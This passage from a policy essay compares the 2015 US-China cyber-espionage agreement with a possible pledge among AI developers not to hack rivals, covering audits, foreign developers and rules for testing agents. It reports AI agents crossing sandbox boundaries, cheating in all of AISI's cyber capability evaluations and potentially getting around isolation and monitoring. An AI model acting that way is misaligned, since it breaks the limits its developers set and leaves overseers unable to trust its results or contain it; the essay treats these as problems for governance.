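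The hackers may also have gotten better at hiding. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, so its count could have fallen because fewer attacks were clumsy, even if the total number of attacks had not. It described the remaining activity as more focused and still successful. China also shifted much of this work from the military to its civilian intelligence service, whose hackers had a reputation for being more careful.

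The steepest fall came in the months just before the announcement. This suggests that the threat of sanctions mattered at least as much as the text of the agreement, though China may also have started to hold back during the negotiations. The agreement probably helped by giving China a clear way to avoid the sanctions.

The effect didn't last. In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. The next month, US prosecutors charged two men they linked to Chinese intelligence. They accused the men's group of breaking into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and using them to reach the clients. China denied the accusations. A trade war had also worsened relations, so there was less to gain from keeping the promise.

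Like the 2015 agreement, a pledge among AI companies would set a narrow rule that everyone can understand, and it would depend on security companies and victims to notice violations. But Obama could threaten sanctions, while a developer can do little more than sue a rival, cut off its access or go to the press. A pledge would therefore need some outside pressure, perhaps from large customers or governments that buy AI.

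Companies have an advantage over intelligence services because a developer can open its logs to an outside investigator, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done to some extent, while no intelligence service would let a foreign auditor read its files. Deliberate break-ins by companies are already illegal, but a pledge could add an agreement to accept inspection and give up stolen material.

### Objections to a pledge

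Auditors would mostly be unable to verify a pledge if a developer cheated carefully, because it could run the operation on separate computers that no auditor knows about. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title, and appeared when leading AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. Even with access, an auditor may see only what the company chose to keep on the inspected systems.

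Even so, a developer hiding an intrusion from an audit would need more people to keep quiet, and some of them would have to lie to the auditor. Nobody could fully verify compliance with the 2015 agreement either, but it may have reduced theft for a while. A pledge without an audit would be worth much less, because rivals would have to trust the company they suspect.

Developers abroad are a more serious problem for preventing espionage. The Frontier Model Forum would be an obvious place to negotiate a pledge, but its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are all American, according to the Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. A company trying to catch up may have the most to gain from stealing, and the Chinese developers accused of distillation continued after Anthropic banned their accounts.

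American companies would give up very little by signing, even if nobody else joined, because hacking rivals is already illegal. By contrast, a developer that slows down its research alone may fall behind. Rules for tests would also cover most of the known accidents even if only American companies adopted them, because these accidents mostly involved American models. *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* (Morris) also names China's Moonshot AI among the developers whose models crossed test boundaries, but this is a brief mention in a trade publication and needs confirmation. Others could join later, as happened with the 2015 rule, which began with two countries before the G20 adopted it.

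A pledge that covers only deliberate intrusion does nothing about agents that act without orders, so the rules for tests matter more at present. Among those rules, written limits and warning notices work only if the agent respects them, and AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Isolation and monitoring are more reliable because they can work against a disobedient agent, at least until it finds a way around them.

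Developers could also write the pledge to cover any unauthorised access by an agent they run, whether or not anyone ordered it. A company then couldn't escape blame by saying it hadn't meant to break in. Few developers would sign an absolute guarantee, since none can be sure its sandbox has no unknown flaws. They might accept a narrower promise to follow the rules for tests, let an outsider check that they do, and stop testing when they find they haven't.
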